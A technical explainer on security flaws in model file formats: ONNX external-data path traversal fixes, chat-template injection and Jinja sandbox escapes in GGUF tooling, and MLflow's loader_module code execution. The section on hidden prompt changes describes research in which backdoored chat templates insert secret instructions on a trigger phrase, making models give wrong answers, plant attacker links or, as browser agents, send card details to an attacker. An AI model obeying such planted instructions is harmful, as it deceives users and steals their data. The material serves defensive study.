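ONNX Runtime Extensions is a ready-made library of custom operators for preparing text, images and sound. With it, a single ONNX file can take in a sentence, tokenize it and run the language model. Users have to install Extensions separately, and each program has to register it explicitly. Registering it makes more code available to a model, but the model's author can't add to that code.

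Extensions can also turn a Python function into an operator. ONNX Runtime's *Creating custom operators using Python functions* shows how a developer writes the function in their own program and marks it with `onnx_op`, giving the operator's name and input types. The model refers to the operator by name. The function stays in the program that runs the model, unlike the function in a Keras Lambda layer, so anyone using the model elsewhere has to supply the function again.

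PyOp, the operator in the GitHub discussion, was riskier. According to ONNX Runtime's *How to use the Python Operator (PyOp)*, the model file specified a Python module, a class and a method, and ONNX Runtime imported and called them. Hydra does something similar with `_target_`, and a hostile model file could in principle have specified a class already on the victim's machine. The model's author couldn't include the Python code in the model, though, because the user had to copy the module into a folder that Python searches.

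PyOp was also unavailable by default, and users had to compile their own copy of ONNX Runtime with a special option to get it. Microsoft's developers deprecated it and later deleted it. In *Delete pyop*, Sun gives maintenance as the reason, because the code no longer compiled with the latest version of NumPy and the project itself used the option only in one automated test on macOS. The deletion removed the only one of these features that let a model file specify which Python code to run.

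### Weights in separate files

ONNX stores models with Protocol Buffers, or protobuf, Google's format for structured data. A protobuf file can't exceed 2 GB, and sdpython's *External Data and Big Models* notes that language models such as Llama are usually larger. A model with seven billion weights needs about 14 GB at two bytes per weight. ONNX gets around the limit by keeping the weights in other files, called *external data*, and recording only where to find them.

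For each array, the model file can give a location, an offset and a length. In an example from mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction*, a table of 1,024 by 10 numbers is in `weights.bin`, starts at byte 262,144 and takes up 40,960 bytes. The location is relative to the model's folder, so the loader joins it to the folder's path and opens the file at the resulting path.

The location is text that the model's author wrote. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so a location with enough of them can lead from the model's folder to any file on the same disk, which is called path traversal. If the location points to a private key or a password file, a loader that doesn't prevent path traversal will copy that file into the model as though it were an array of weights.

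Reading a secret this way doesn't run any code. It also doesn't send the secret to the attacker, because a standard ONNX graph can't send data over a network. The attacker can get the secret only if the victim either runs the model as a public service, where its output could reveal the secret, or loads the model, saves it again with the weights inside and shares the new copy.

### Path checks in the `onnx` package

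The developers of the `onnx` package repaired its path checks several times:

| CVE | Check at the time | What the check overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| 2022-25882 | none | any path that led out of the folder |
| 2024-27318 | removed dots and slashes from the start of the path | dots later in the path, and full Windows paths |
| 2026-27489 and 2026-34447 | rejected full paths and any path that climbed out, and required an ordinary file | symbolic links |
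| 2026-34446 | looked for symbolic links | hard links |
| 2026-49114 | when saving, checked whether the file already existed | a symbolic link at the destination |

The first fix deleted every dot and slash at the beginning of a path, which stopped the simplest attacks but left the rest of the path unchecked. A path could still begin with the name of a real subfolder and then lead back out of it, and an attacker could easily supply that subfolder by distributing the model with a folder of weights. A full Windows path also passed, because it starts with a drive letter. The developer had described the method as "very basic" in a code comment, reproduced in HiddenLayer's *Path sanitization bypass leading to arbitrary read* (2024), and had written that someone should expand it. HiddenLayer found the flaw in every version from 1.4.0 to 1.15.0.

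The next check was much better. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026), the package rejected empty and absolute paths, simplified the rest and refused any that still contained two dots. It then joined the path to the model's folder and confirmed that an ordinary file existed there. But if the path led to a *symbolic link*, a small file that redirects programs to another file, this last test followed the link and examined its target. A link called `weights.bin` inside the model's folder could therefore point to a secret file anywhere on the machine and still pass every test.

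The attacker can deliver such a link in a compressed archive along with the model, as Corgea's *onnx Vulnerable to Path Traversal via Symlink* describes. The victim unpacks the archive, which creates the link, and then loads the model.

Two CVE records appeared on April 1, 2026 for what seems to be the same weakness. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) scores it 8.7 out of 10, while GitLab gives the other record 5.5. The higher score was calculated with a newer version of the scoring system, on the assumption that the victim doesn't have to do anything, although somebody has to load the model. Debian's *CVE-2026-27489* calls the problem a minor issue for stable releases of Debian, a widely used Linux system, and in May 2026 all the versions Debian supplied were still vulnerable.

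A *hard link* is a second name for an existing file. It is harder to detect than a symbolic link because it involves no redirection and looks like an ordinary file. OSV's *GHSA-cmw6-hcpp-c6jp* (2026) reports that the package tested for symbolic links but never counted how many names a file had. This doesn't quite match the account of CVE-2026-34447, in which the package had no effective test for symbolic links either. The reporters of the two flaws may have examined different stages of the code.

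A hard link can exist only on the same disk as the file it names, so an attacker can't send the victim a finished one. A program on the victim's machine has to create it. OSV's entry therefore overstates the risk when it warns that a single malicious model is enough to steal secrets silently. The score of 4.7 in OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026), which rates the attack as complex, is more realistic.

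### When the package writes instead of reads

The write-side flaw is the only one in the table that could plausibly lead to running code. When a user saves a model with external data, the package writes the weights to the location recorded in the model. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-49114* explains that the package checked whether the file existed and then opened it without refusing symbolic links. If an attacker had already put a link there, the package would append the weights to the file it pointed to. Enginsight mentions scheduled jobs and the list of SSH keys accepted for login as possible targets.

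The bytes that the package adds are weights, so an attacker who also supplied the model could choose them. But the attacker also needs permission to write in the folder where the victim saves models. An attacker might have that permission on a shared research server, but someone who has only published a model on a hub doesn't.

Version 1.21.0 fixed the four link flaws. MITRE published *CVE-2026-49114* (2026), the record for the write-side flaw, on August 21, more than four months after the April advisories for the others had named 1.21.0 as the version to install. Anyone who had upgraded in response to those advisories was already protected.

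### Copied settings and a silenced warning

The same release fixed a flaw in how the package read the location, offset and length. Each is stored as a name and a value, both text strings, and the package copied every pair onto a Python object without checking the name. Transformers had the same flaw when it copied unknown entries from `config.json`, and a hostile repository could use it to run code. The consequences in ONNX were smaller. OSV's *GHSA-538c-55jv-c5g9* (2026) gives the example of a model with a declared length of nine petabytes, which makes the loader try to reserve more memory than any computer has.

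OSV's entry suggests two further dangers. The first is that a negative offset lets a model read parts of a file it shouldn't. ONNX's *External Data Security* contradicts this and is more likely to be right, because Python raises an error for a negative offset. A negative length, however, makes Python read the whole file. The second danger is that a model could overwrite the internal entries that tell Python an object's type. ONNX's maintainers accept that this could confuse the program, but they describe other injected entries as a risk for future code, since nothing in the package uses them today. Neither document describes an attack that runs commands.

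The maintainers now allow only five names, reject negative numbers, and compare the offset and length with the actual size of the file before reading it. The last check is the most valuable because it still applies to models built without the package's own tools.

Another flaw was in `onnx.hub.load()`, which downloads a model from a GitHub repository and asks for confirmation if the repository isn't trusted. Passing `silent=True`, which sounds as if it only reduces on-screen messages, also skipped the confirmation. Corgea's *ONNX Untrusted Model Repository Warnings Suppressed by silent=True in onnx.hub.load()* adds that the download's integrity check didn't help, because the package compared the file with a hash stored in the same repository, and an attacker who controls the repository can change both.

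OSV's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026) lists all ONNX versions up to 1.20.1 as affected, with no known fix when the record appeared in March 2026. job4you's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026) says that an attacker could combine this flaw with a file-reading flaw to steal SSH keys when a model loads. Combining them is plausible, since suppressing the confirmation prompt makes it easier to get a hostile model onto a machine. But loading the model would only copy the keys into its memory, and the attacker would still have to retrieve them.

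### ONNX Runtime learns about the Hugging Face cache

Until early 2026, ONNX Runtime had no check of its own to keep external data inside the model's folder. Aikido's *onnxruntime is vulnerable to Path Traversal* lists versions 1.21.0 to 1.24.0 as affected. *Address security issue of loading arbitrary files as external data* (yuslepukhin, 2025) fixed this by rejecting absolute paths, resolving every other path, including any links, and requiring the result to be inside the model's folder. The fix was released in version 1.24.1 in February 2026.

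Within days, people complained that legitimate models no longer loaded. When Hugging Face's software downloads a model, it puts the actual files in a folder called `blobs` and fills another folder, `snapshots`, with symbolic links to them. This saves space when several versions of a model share a file. ONNX Runtime now treated every set of external weights in that cache as an attempt to escape. One user wrote that the change had broken large models in their speech-recognition library. yuslepukhin said "Reverting is not an option" but offered to let applications list extra permitted folders.

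The developers found a better solution for version 1.24.2. ONNX Runtime's *Enable Robust Symlink Support for External Data (HF Cache Support)* requires a file's real location to be inside either the folder from which the user loaded the model or the folder that holds the real model file. In Hugging Face's cache, the model file and its weights are both links into `blobs`, so the weights meet the second condition. A link to a private key elsewhere on the machine meets neither condition.

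The rule was sound, but some ways of loading a model didn't apply it:

- A program can pass a model to ONNX Runtime from memory instead of from a file. If it didn't also name a folder, ONNX Runtime failed to check properly for paths that climbed upwards. ONNX Runtime's *Fix validation for external data paths for models loaded from bytes* records the repair, which came in 1.24.3, and ONNX Runtime's *Cleanup external data path validation* later extended it to symbolic links.
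- *Sparse* arrays, which consist mostly of zeros and store only the other values, went through a separate function with no path check. The developers added one in May 2026, according to ONNX Runtime's *Validate sparse tensor external file paths*. They postponed work on a related problem that could let a model read arbitrary parts of the program's memory.
- ONNX Runtime can hand a model to TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for fast inference. When it reloaded weights into a TensorRT model, most of the calls had the path check turned off. ONNX Runtime's *Fix path traversal in TensorRT EP RefitEngine* adds that in one file the logic was backwards, so the check was off in exactly the case that needed it. Version 1.29.0 removed the option to turn it off.

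The consent checks in Diffusers and Transformers had the same weakness. These ONNX Runtime flaws were less serious, because a missed check exposed data instead of running a stranger's Python. Because of these flaws, a user who loads untrusted models should have at least version 1.29.0, not 1.24.1, which is usually given as the fix.

### Four layers of defence, and a different rule in onnx-ir

ONNX's security document sets out what the `onnx` package now does before it reads external data:

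| Layer | What the package does | Main attack it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | works out the file's real location and requires it to be inside the model's folder | two dots in a path, and links that lead outside |
| 2 | rejects the file if it is a symbolic link | links to secret files |
| 3 | opens the file in a way that refuses links, then verifies what it opened | swapping the file after the check |
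| 4 | rejects any file with more than one name | hard links |

The layers overlap on purpose. Layer 1 would have stopped the attacks of 2022 and 2024 and the symbolic links of 2026, and layer 2 mainly gives users a clearer error message. Layer 3 addresses the gap between checking a path and opening it, when someone with access to the folder could replace the file with a link. On recent versions of Linux, the package removes this gap by having the operating system check and open the file in a single step. Elsewhere, it may have to open the file first and then confirm that it is the one it checked.

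When saving a model, the package applies only layers 1 and 3, because the file may not exist yet. Layer 3 also detects hard links by checking the file's link count after opening it.

The maintainers wrote protections for Windows, but their tests for symbolic and hard links don't run there, even though Corgea's advisory says the symbolic-link flaw was not limited to Unix systems. The maintainers have begun *fuzzing* the code, which means feeding it large numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks. The fuzzing covers reading and writing external data but not yet the reference implementation.

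A related library, onnx-ir, lets Python programs inspect and modify ONNX models. It checks the text of a file's path, then the file's real location, and then how many names (hard links) the file has. Unlike the `onnx` package, it accepts a symbolic link if the target is inside the model's folder. According to ONNX's documentation for the library, people legitimately use such links, for example to share one weights file between models, and a link within the folder can't expose anything outside it.

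That reasoning is convincing. Taken literally, the strict rule in `onnx` rejects external weights in Hugging Face's cache, where every file is a link. onnx-ir's rule doesn't solve this either, because the links lead out of the `snapshots` folder. Of the three programs, only ONNX Runtime has a rule designed for the way many people store models.

onnx-ir is weaker than `onnx` in two other respects. It checks a file and opens it in separate steps, so an attacker who can change the folder at the right moment could still swap in a link. Its developers plan to fix this. The other weakness is deliberate: if a program doesn't specify the model's folder, onnx-ir skips all three checks. The developers' reasons are that a programmer who writes the paths in their own code doesn't need protection from them, and that the library may read a model's structure before it knows the folder. But the empty setting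 is the default, so a programmer who forgets it gets no protection and no warning. Keras's developers made safe mode fail closed in a similar case, whereas onnx-ir's documentation tells programmers to set the folder whenever they load an untrusted model.

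## Is a chat template text or code? Jinja templates in model files

In ONNX, a short piece of text in the model file became dangerous because programs acted on it without enough checks. A chat template is also text, but programs evaluate it as code whenever they prepare a prompt, and no consent flag applies. Whether a hostile template can run commands depends on the *template engine*, the component that evaluates it.

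### Why chat models need a template

Developers train each chat model on conversations formatted with its own markers, and the model performs much worse with another model's markers. According to Hugging Face, if the marker that opens the model's reply is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

A template spares users from learning each notation. This one is shorter than most and uses ordinary words where a real model would have special markers:

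```jinja
{%- for message in messages %}
    {{- message['role'] + ' wrote: ' + message['content'] + '\n' }}
{%- endfor %}
{%- if add_generation_prompt %}
    {{- 'assistant wrote:' }}
{%- endif %}
```

Jinja replaces each expression in double braces with its value, and the lines with percent signs control the loop and the condition. If the conversation contains one message, with the role `user` and the text "Is it raining?", the output is "user wrote: Is it raining?" followed by "assistant wrote:" on a new line, after which the model generates its reply.

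Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* notes that some real templates exceed 100 lines, because a model that can use tools, such as a calculator, needs a description of each tool and its arguments in the prompt. A simple list of markers couldn't handle that, which is a good reason to use a programming language. Kimi K3's developers went further and wrote the prompt format in Python.

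### Where the template is and when it runs

A model in Transformers can have more than one chat template, stored in `tokenizer_config.json` or in separate files. If one is named `tool_use`, for example, Transformers selects it automatically when the user supplies tools, so anyone who checks only the default template may miss the one that runs.

Many people download models as GGUF files instead. GGUF is a single-file format popular for *quantized* models, whose weights have reduced precision so that the models fit on smaller computers. A GGUF file contains no pickle data or Python source files, but its metadata has a field called `tokenizer.chat_template`. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026. The companies that train models usually publish the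 full-precision weights, and volunteers make most of the GGUF files, so the template a user runs often comes from a file made by someone who had no part in training the model.

In either case, a hostile template does nothing until the software formats the user's first message, so a tool that watches only the loading call would miss the attack.

### How an expression can reach the operating system

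Programmers have long used Jinja to build web pages. Normally a site's developers write the template and visitors supply only the data that fills it. In a *template injection* attack, an attacker gets their own text evaluated as a template. With a downloaded model, the author doesn't need to inject anything because they supply the whole template.

The Python version of Jinja gives templates real Python objects. The conversation is a Python list, and a template can call methods on the text inside it, for example to convert it to lower case. Python objects also have internal attributes that link each object to its class, and the class to other parts of the running program. An expression in a template can follow these links from a harmless piece of text to a function that runs system commands, much as in one of the Skops flaws. This is code reuse, so the template doesn't need a Python file or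 an import statement.

Jinja has a sandboxed environment to prevent templates from running arbitrary Python code. It checks attribute access and function calls as the template runs, and blocks internal attributes that a template could use to reach such code. Transformers uses a stricter version, `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, which also stops a template from changing the lists and dictionaries it receives. Jinja's ordinary `Environment` has none of these checks, and the programmer has to choose which environment to use.

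TensorFlow's developers recommend sandboxing the whole process, but Jinja's sandbox restricts only the template. The program around it keeps its usual access to files and the network, and a template that escapes the sandbox gets the same access unless the user has isolated the program separately.

| CVE | Software | What a hostile template could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-34359 | llama-cpp-python | run commands | 0.2.72 |
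| 2024-56326 | Jinja | escape the sandbox in programs with a suitable custom filter | 3.1.5 |
| 2025-27516 | Jinja | escape the sandbox | 3.1.6 |
| 2025-61620 | vLLM | use up processor time or memory | 0.11.0 |
| 2026-5760 | SGLang | run commands | probably 0.5.11 |
| 2026-18581 | llama.cpp | stop the program | no version listed |

### Two programs without the sandbox

llama-cpp-python lets Python programs use llama.cpp, which is written in C++. When it opened a GGUF file, it took the chat template from the metadata and gave it to Jinja's ordinary environment. OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024) explains that it parsed the template while setting up the model and evaluated it later, to build the prompt. An attacker could therefore publish a GGUF file that ran commands once the victim started a conversation.

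GitLab's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024) scores the flaw 9.6 out of 10 and lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as affected. OSV's list goes back to 0.1.29, apparently because its record has no starting version. GitLab's entry is out of date in stating that no solution is available. Kodem's *CVE-2024-34359* lists the fix in 0.2.72, from May 2024, and Fogel and colleagues give the same version.

It is unclear whether anyone has used the flaw against a victim. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024) shows that it isn't in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. The same entry lists a 61.8% probability under EPSS, a system that forecasts whether attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. That forecast is a reason to upgrade, although it isn't evidence of an attack.

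Nearly two years later, CERT/CC described the same mistake in SGLang. SGLang has a *reranking* endpoint, a web address that takes a question and some documents and uses a model to sort the documents by relevance. The code behind it set up Jinja without the sandbox. An attacker had to get the server's operator to load a hostile GGUF file, and then someone had to send a reranking request. An ordinary customer could send that request, so the attacker didn't need access to the server.

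CERT/CC recommended switching to `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, but SGLang's maintainers did not respond. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which implies that 0.5.11 has a fix.

This kind of flaw is easier to prevent than the ones in Keras safe mode. Reviewers can search a program for every place where it sets up Jinja and check that it uses the sandbox, instead of having to decide whether each of hundreds of functions is safe. But many programs format prompts, some in several places, and every one of those places has to use the sandbox. A Python program can reduce the risk by calling the Transformers function for formatting prompts instead of setting up Jinja itself.

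Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that attackers used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, partly through template injection in the dataset's configuration.

### How well the sandbox holds

Two escapes from Jinja's sandbox involved Python's text-formatting method `format`, which Hydra 1.4 blocks as a target. The sandbox allows templates to call `format` but intercepts the call and applies its own checks.

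The first escape, CVE-2024-56326, avoided the interception because of an oversight in how the sandbox detected such calls, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1475* (2026). A template could store a reference to the method and pass it to a *filter*, a function that a template applies to a value, and the filter would then make the call. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-56326* (2024) notes that none of Jinja's built-in filters does this, so the attack worked only in programs that had added a filter that did. Jinja's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.1.5, in December 2024.

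Transformers' documentation suggests that this escape was a small risk in that library. It lists two extra functions that a template may call, neither of which calls another function for the template. One raises an error, and the other returns the current date and time.

The second escape, which the developers fixed in Jinja 3.1.6 in March 2025, was more serious for people who run downloaded models. Jinja's built-in `attr` filter fetches an attribute by name. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-27516*, a template could use it to get the `format` method without the sandbox's protection, and then run any Python code. The attack needed no custom filter, so in principle it worked in any program that rendered untrusted templates in the sandbox, including Transformers. Jinja is a separate package, so a user who upgrades Transformers may still have a vulnerable sandbox.

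OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1472* (2026) describes a bug in Jinja's compiler that lets an attacker run code whether or not the program uses the sandbox, but the attacker must control both the template's filename and its content. That is unlikely with chat templates, because the software normally reads the template from the model's metadata or settings and passes it to Jinja as text, with no filename from the attacker. The "2026" in the identifier is misleading, because OSV added entries for several older Jinja flaws in July 2026, including the one from December 2024.

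Jinja's developers have treated these escapes as vulnerabilities and fixed them, so in practice the sandbox is a security boundary. Google's security team declined to call Keras safe mode one. The sandbox also has to allow less than safe mode does, because a chat template only has to produce text, not build layers or open files. No later escape from the Python engine seems to have become public. That is encouraging, and Jinja's long use in web development has given more people reason to test it than most model loaders. Still, the sandbox filters access to a powerful language from inside that language, and one overlooked method was enough to defeat it twice.

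### Templates that don't finish

The sandbox doesn't limit how much time or memory a template uses in total. This matters most on a shared server, where one slow request can delay everyone else's.

vLLM's server allowed customers to send their own chat template with a request. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61620* (2025) reports that a customer could use this to exhaust the server's processor or memory. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* attributes the problem to excessive looping or recursion inside Jinja. Blocking the `chat_template` field would not have been enough, because a customer could also put a template inside `chat_template_kwargs`, a field for extra template settings, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026) explains. The flaw affected versions from 0.5.1 until the fix in 0.11.0, according to GCVE's *GHSA-6fvq-23cw-5628*. Red Hat rates it as moderate because the attacker needs a login or some other way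 to supply templates.

The settings field caused another problem a month later. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025), vLLM used these settings before validating them properly, so a customer could block the server for long periods.

In both cases the attacker was a customer, and the model itself could be harmless. A model's author could also write an endless or very slow template, but would gain little from it. The operator would notice that the model never answered, unless only a particular message triggered the loop. A time limit on formatting would protect against either attacker.

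### Engines with no Python underneath

Some programs evaluate templates outside Python. Hugging Face says JavaScript and Rust engines are common where companies deploy models, and llama.cpp has its own engine in C++. According to llama.cpp's documentation, its templates work with a few basic types, such as numbers, text and lists, and with functions its developers wrote for them. These values aren't Python objects, so a template can't follow links between such objects to reach a function that runs commands.

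The same GGUF file could therefore use that technique to run commands through an old copy of llama-cpp-python, but not through llama.cpp's own server. llama.cpp's approach gives stronger protection than Jinja's sandbox. A missed check in the sandbox can expose all of Python, whereas a template in llama.cpp could call a dangerous function only if someone had added one to llama.cpp.

The remaining danger is a bug in the engine. llama.cpp previously used a small engine called Minja, which other local AI programs, such as GPT4All, also adopted. Minja's developer, ochafik, writes in *minja.hpp* that the library doesn't access files or the web, but warns that a hostile template might trigger a bug and expose the user's conversations. ochafik adds that Minja has had only limited fuzz testing and that functions added by other programmers increase the risk. Minja is also written in C++, which gives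 less protection than Python against memory errors.

So far, the published evidence on llama.cpp's newer engine is one much milder bug, which is a small sample for an engine this new. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18581* (2026) describes a malformed template that makes the parser fail an internal check. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18581* (2026) classes the result as denial of service, meaning the program stops working. INCIBE gives the bug 1.9 out of 10 on the newest scoring system and reports that the project had not responded to the person who found it.

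A separate engine also has to reproduce Jinja's behaviour exactly, because even a misplaced space can make a model perform worse. Minja's tests check this by rendering popular models' templates in both Python and C++ and comparing the results. This work is ongoing because Minja supports only the parts of Jinja that major models use, and a new model may need another part.

### Hidden changes to the prompt

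No engine can stop a template from adding text to the prompt, because that is what templates are for. Fogel and colleagues, of Pillar Security and Fujitsu, used this to build a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses. They added fewer than ten lines to a GGUF model's template. If the user's latest message contained a certain phrase, the template put a secret instruction at the start of the prompt. Otherwise it produced the same text as the original template, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor.

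In one experiment, the instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy across 18 models fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present. In another, the instruction was to include the attacker's web address in the answers. About 90% of responses contained the address when it was supposed to be visible, and 81% when it was supposed to be hidden in a comment that a web page wouldn't display. The researchers repeated the tests with three of the models on four engines, including llama.cpp and vLLM, and the success rate changed by less than 5% on average. llama.cpp's protection against Python code therefore doesn't stop this attack.

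*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects in text classification. In tests on six open and three closed models, hidden instructions made models return the attacker's chosen label up to 100% of the time. The closed-model results are less relevant to downloaded models, because the companies that run closed models normally apply their own templates.

These success rates are unsurprising, since developers train chat models to follow instructions at the start of the prompt. Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning in either study, which is more worrying. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to check the templates, but it detected only a small fraction of the malicious ones.

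llama.cpp has a feature that might seem to help. It can record which parts of a prompt came from the user, so that a server can refuse to treat a marker typed by the user as a real one. But it counts the template's own text as trusted, so an instruction in a hostile template would pass.

A hidden instruction can also lead to running code if the model is an *agent*, which can take actions on the user's behalf. Fogel and colleagues connected a poisoned model to browser-use, a program that lets a model operate a web browser, and had it buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials, when the payment form appeared, the model ran a line of JavaScript that sent the card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. The template never left its sandbox, because the model ran the code with permissions the user had given it. In a larger test of tool use, the attack succeeded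 61% and 69% of the time with two models but only 19% with a third, which often worked on the user's task instead or ran out of space while reasoning.

Unlike altered weights, an altered template is readable text. The researchers released a tool that compares a GGUF file's template with the one in the original developer's repository. They doubt this would work at scale, because companies often customise templates for good reasons and the tool would flag every change.

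Their own figures suggest that a hub could still do it. The 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates. Reviewers could read that many, and the hub could then mark any file whose template wasn't on the reviewed list. This would catch both templates that attack Python and those that alter the prompt. When the researchers published their paper, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, had committed to a fix. Meanwhile, users can copy the template from the original developer's repository and use it in place of the one in the GGUF file.

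## Can a package that contains Python be loaded safely? MLflow and serving formats

A chat template only turns messages into a prompt. Companies that put models into service often need several more steps, which their developers usually write in Python. For example, a model that predicts loan defaults may expect an age where the customer database has a date of birth, and incomes on the same scale as in training. If the serving program prepares the data differently from how it was prepared in training, the predictions can be wrong without any error message.

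Deployment formats avoid this by packaging the preparation code with the weights. The package may also include custom prediction logic, such as a rule for combining two models' answers, and a list of the exact library versions that the model needs. Besides MLflow, at least four well-known formats can carry Python:

| Format | Code in the package | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| TorchServe model archive | a handler that prepares inputs, calls the model and formats its output | when the server loads the model, and at each request |
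| Triton's Python backend | a `model.py` file that defines the model's behaviour | when the server loads the model, and at each request |
| BentoML's "Bento" | the source code of the whole prediction service | when the service starts, and at each request |
| torch.package | Python source files next to pickled objects | when a program imports a module or loads an object from the package |

PyTorch's TorchServe and torch.package, NVIDIA's Triton, and BentoML all let a package's author include any Python code, which runs with the permissions of the program that loads it. torch.package keeps a package's modules separate from installed modules with the same names, which prevents version conflicts but doesn't restrict what the code can do. Anyone who runs such a package has to trust its author, as users of PyTorch Hub do.

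### What an MLflow model contains

An MLflow model is a folder with an `MLmodel` file at the top level. That file lists the model's *flavors*, the ways a program can load it. According to MLflow, a scikit-learn model has two. The `sklearn` flavor loads the original scikit-learn object. The `python_function` flavor, or *PyFunc*, wraps the model in a standard interface with a `predict` method, so a deployment tool can run the model whichever library produced it. All of MLflow's built-in flavors include PyFunc.

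A typical folder looks like this:

| File or folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| `MLmodel` | the flavors and how to load each one |
| `model.pkl` or another data file | the trained model |
| `code/` | Python files that the author chose to include |
| `requirements.txt` | packages to install |
| `python_env.yaml` and `conda.yaml` | the Python version and packages, for two different installation tools |
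| `environment_variables.txt` | names of settings the model uses, such as API keys, without their values |

The last file helps operators work out which credentials to give the server. Any code in the package can read those credentials once the server has them.

The PyFunc part of an `MLmodel` file can look like this, in a shortened version of an example from MLflow's source code:

```yaml
python_function:
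  loader_module: mlflow.sklearn
  data: data/model.pkl
  code: code
```

The `loader_module` entry, which MLflow requires, names the Python module that can rebuild the model. Here it is MLflow's own module for scikit-learn. The optional `code` entry gives the folder of bundled Python files. When a user calls `mlflow.pyfunc.load_model()`, MLflow does the following:

1. It finds the model's folder, downloading it first if the user gave the address of a model on a server.
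2. It reads the PyFunc entries in `MLmodel`.
3. It puts the bundled code folder at the front of the list of places where Python looks for modules.
4. It imports the module named in `loader_module`.
5. It calls a function in that module, `_load_pyfunc`, which reads the data file and returns the model.

The third step lets a model use its own helper files, since Python imports the first module it finds with the right name. It also lets `loader_module` name a file inside the package. Microsoft, whose Azure cloud service accepts MLflow models, calls `MLmodel` the "single source of truth" for loading a model. Whoever writes that file controls both the module's name and the first place Python looks for it. An attacker can therefore put their own functions in an MLflow model, whereas the hostile settings in a `.nemo` archive could only call functions already on the victim's machine.

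### A flaw or the format's purpose?

HiddenLayer's *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (September 8, 2026) described this behaviour as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-79721. Hostile code in the named module runs at step 4, as soon as MLflow imports the module and before it calls `_load_pyfunc`. The package doesn't need to contain a working model. HiddenLayer rates the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10 and traces it back to version 0.0.1.

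That version number is a good argument against calling it a flaw. MLflow has worked this way since its first release and documents both entries, so no developer broke or forgot a check, and an attacker who uses the entries doesn't bypass one. Apache takes the same view of Spark, its system for processing data across many machines. Its security guidance treats loading a model as "equivalent to loading executable code" and makes the user or the deploying organisation responsible for checking the model.

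It is harder to dismiss HiddenLayer's complaint that MLflow imports the module without an allowlist or any check that the user trusts it. Packages need to be able to carry code, but that doesn't explain why MLflow should run it without the user's permission. Transformers also has to support custom code, but it requires permission first. MLflow's loading call had no equivalent, so someone who opened what looked like an ordinary scikit-learn model got no sign that the model had supplied its own loader.

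HiddenLayer both found the issue and assigned its CVE number, according to *CVE-2026-79721* (2026), Lutra Security's copy of the official record. The number therefore reflects HiddenLayer's own judgement and doesn't settle the question. The record lists every version from 0.0.1 onwards as affected and gives no fixed version.

### Why blocking pickle was not enough

MLflow already had a security setting when HiddenLayer published its report. In June 2024, HiddenLayer had shown that a PyFunc model containing a pickled Python object could run code when a victim loaded it. According to SecureLayer7's *mlflow statsmodels flavor MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION bypass RCE*, MLflow's developers added the setting `MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION` in response to a series of such reports. If an operator sets it to false, MLflow should refuse any model that uses pickle or cloudpickle, an extension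 of pickle that can store more kinds of object, including functions.

The setting has no effect on a Python file in the `code/` folder, because Python imports that file as ordinary source code without calling pickle. *MLflow F002 loader_module Guard Bypass RCE*, a report posted on Hugging Face by an individual, demonstrates this on MLflow 3.12.0 with the setting at false. "Bypass" is slightly unfair, since the setting's name refers only to pickle, but an operator who relied on the setting as a general defence against hostile models would still have been exposed.

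With Models From Code, MLflow's alternative to pickle, the author saves a model as a Python script, and MLflow runs the script to rebuild the model. MLflow's *Models From Code* recommends this for agents and other applications that have no trained weights of their own, and lists "Enhanced Security" among its advantages because people can read and audit the script. A script is easier to review than a pickle file or the bytecode in a Keras Lambda layer, but it can do just as much damage if nobody reviews it. After MLflow's planned switch away from pickle, custom Python models and LangChain applications will use Models From Code by default, so loading them will still run their author's code.

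The pickle setting also failed at its own job in several places. Each flavor has its own loading function, and the developers had to add the check to each one:

- **statsmodels**, a statistics library. SecureLayer7 reports that this loader read pickle files without the check from version 2.1.0 until the fix in 3.15.0.
- **DSPy**, a library for building programs out of calls to language models. A report on Hugging Face, *MLflow DSPy Pickle Deserialization Bypass*, lists versions up to 3.12.0 as affected.
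- **SHAP**, a library that explains a model's predictions. According to another report there, *Security PoC (MLflow shap pickle safety bypass)*, pickle data in an explainer ran before MLflow checked what type of object it had loaded.

For people who can't upgrade, SecureLayer7 suggests setting the pickle option to false and restricting who can upload models. Only the upload restriction helps against the statsmodels flaw, because that loader never checked the pickle option.

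### An option that refuses the model's code

MLflow 3.18.0 introduced a broader setting, `MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION`. The release came out on November 4, 2026, according to Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026), eight weeks after HiddenLayer's report. MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format* doesn't mention the CVE when it explains the setting, but it covers the behaviour that HiddenLayer criticised. With the setting at false, MLflow refuses all of these:

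| What MLflow refuses | Why it could run code |
|---|---|
| any model opened with `mlflow.pyfunc.load_model()` | the model names the module that loads it |
| a model saved with pickle or cloudpickle | reading the file can call functions |
| a model with a code folder | Python may import files from that folder |
| a Models From Code model | loading it runs the script |
| a model in a folder that Python searches, such as the current one | a module name in the model could match one of the model's own files |
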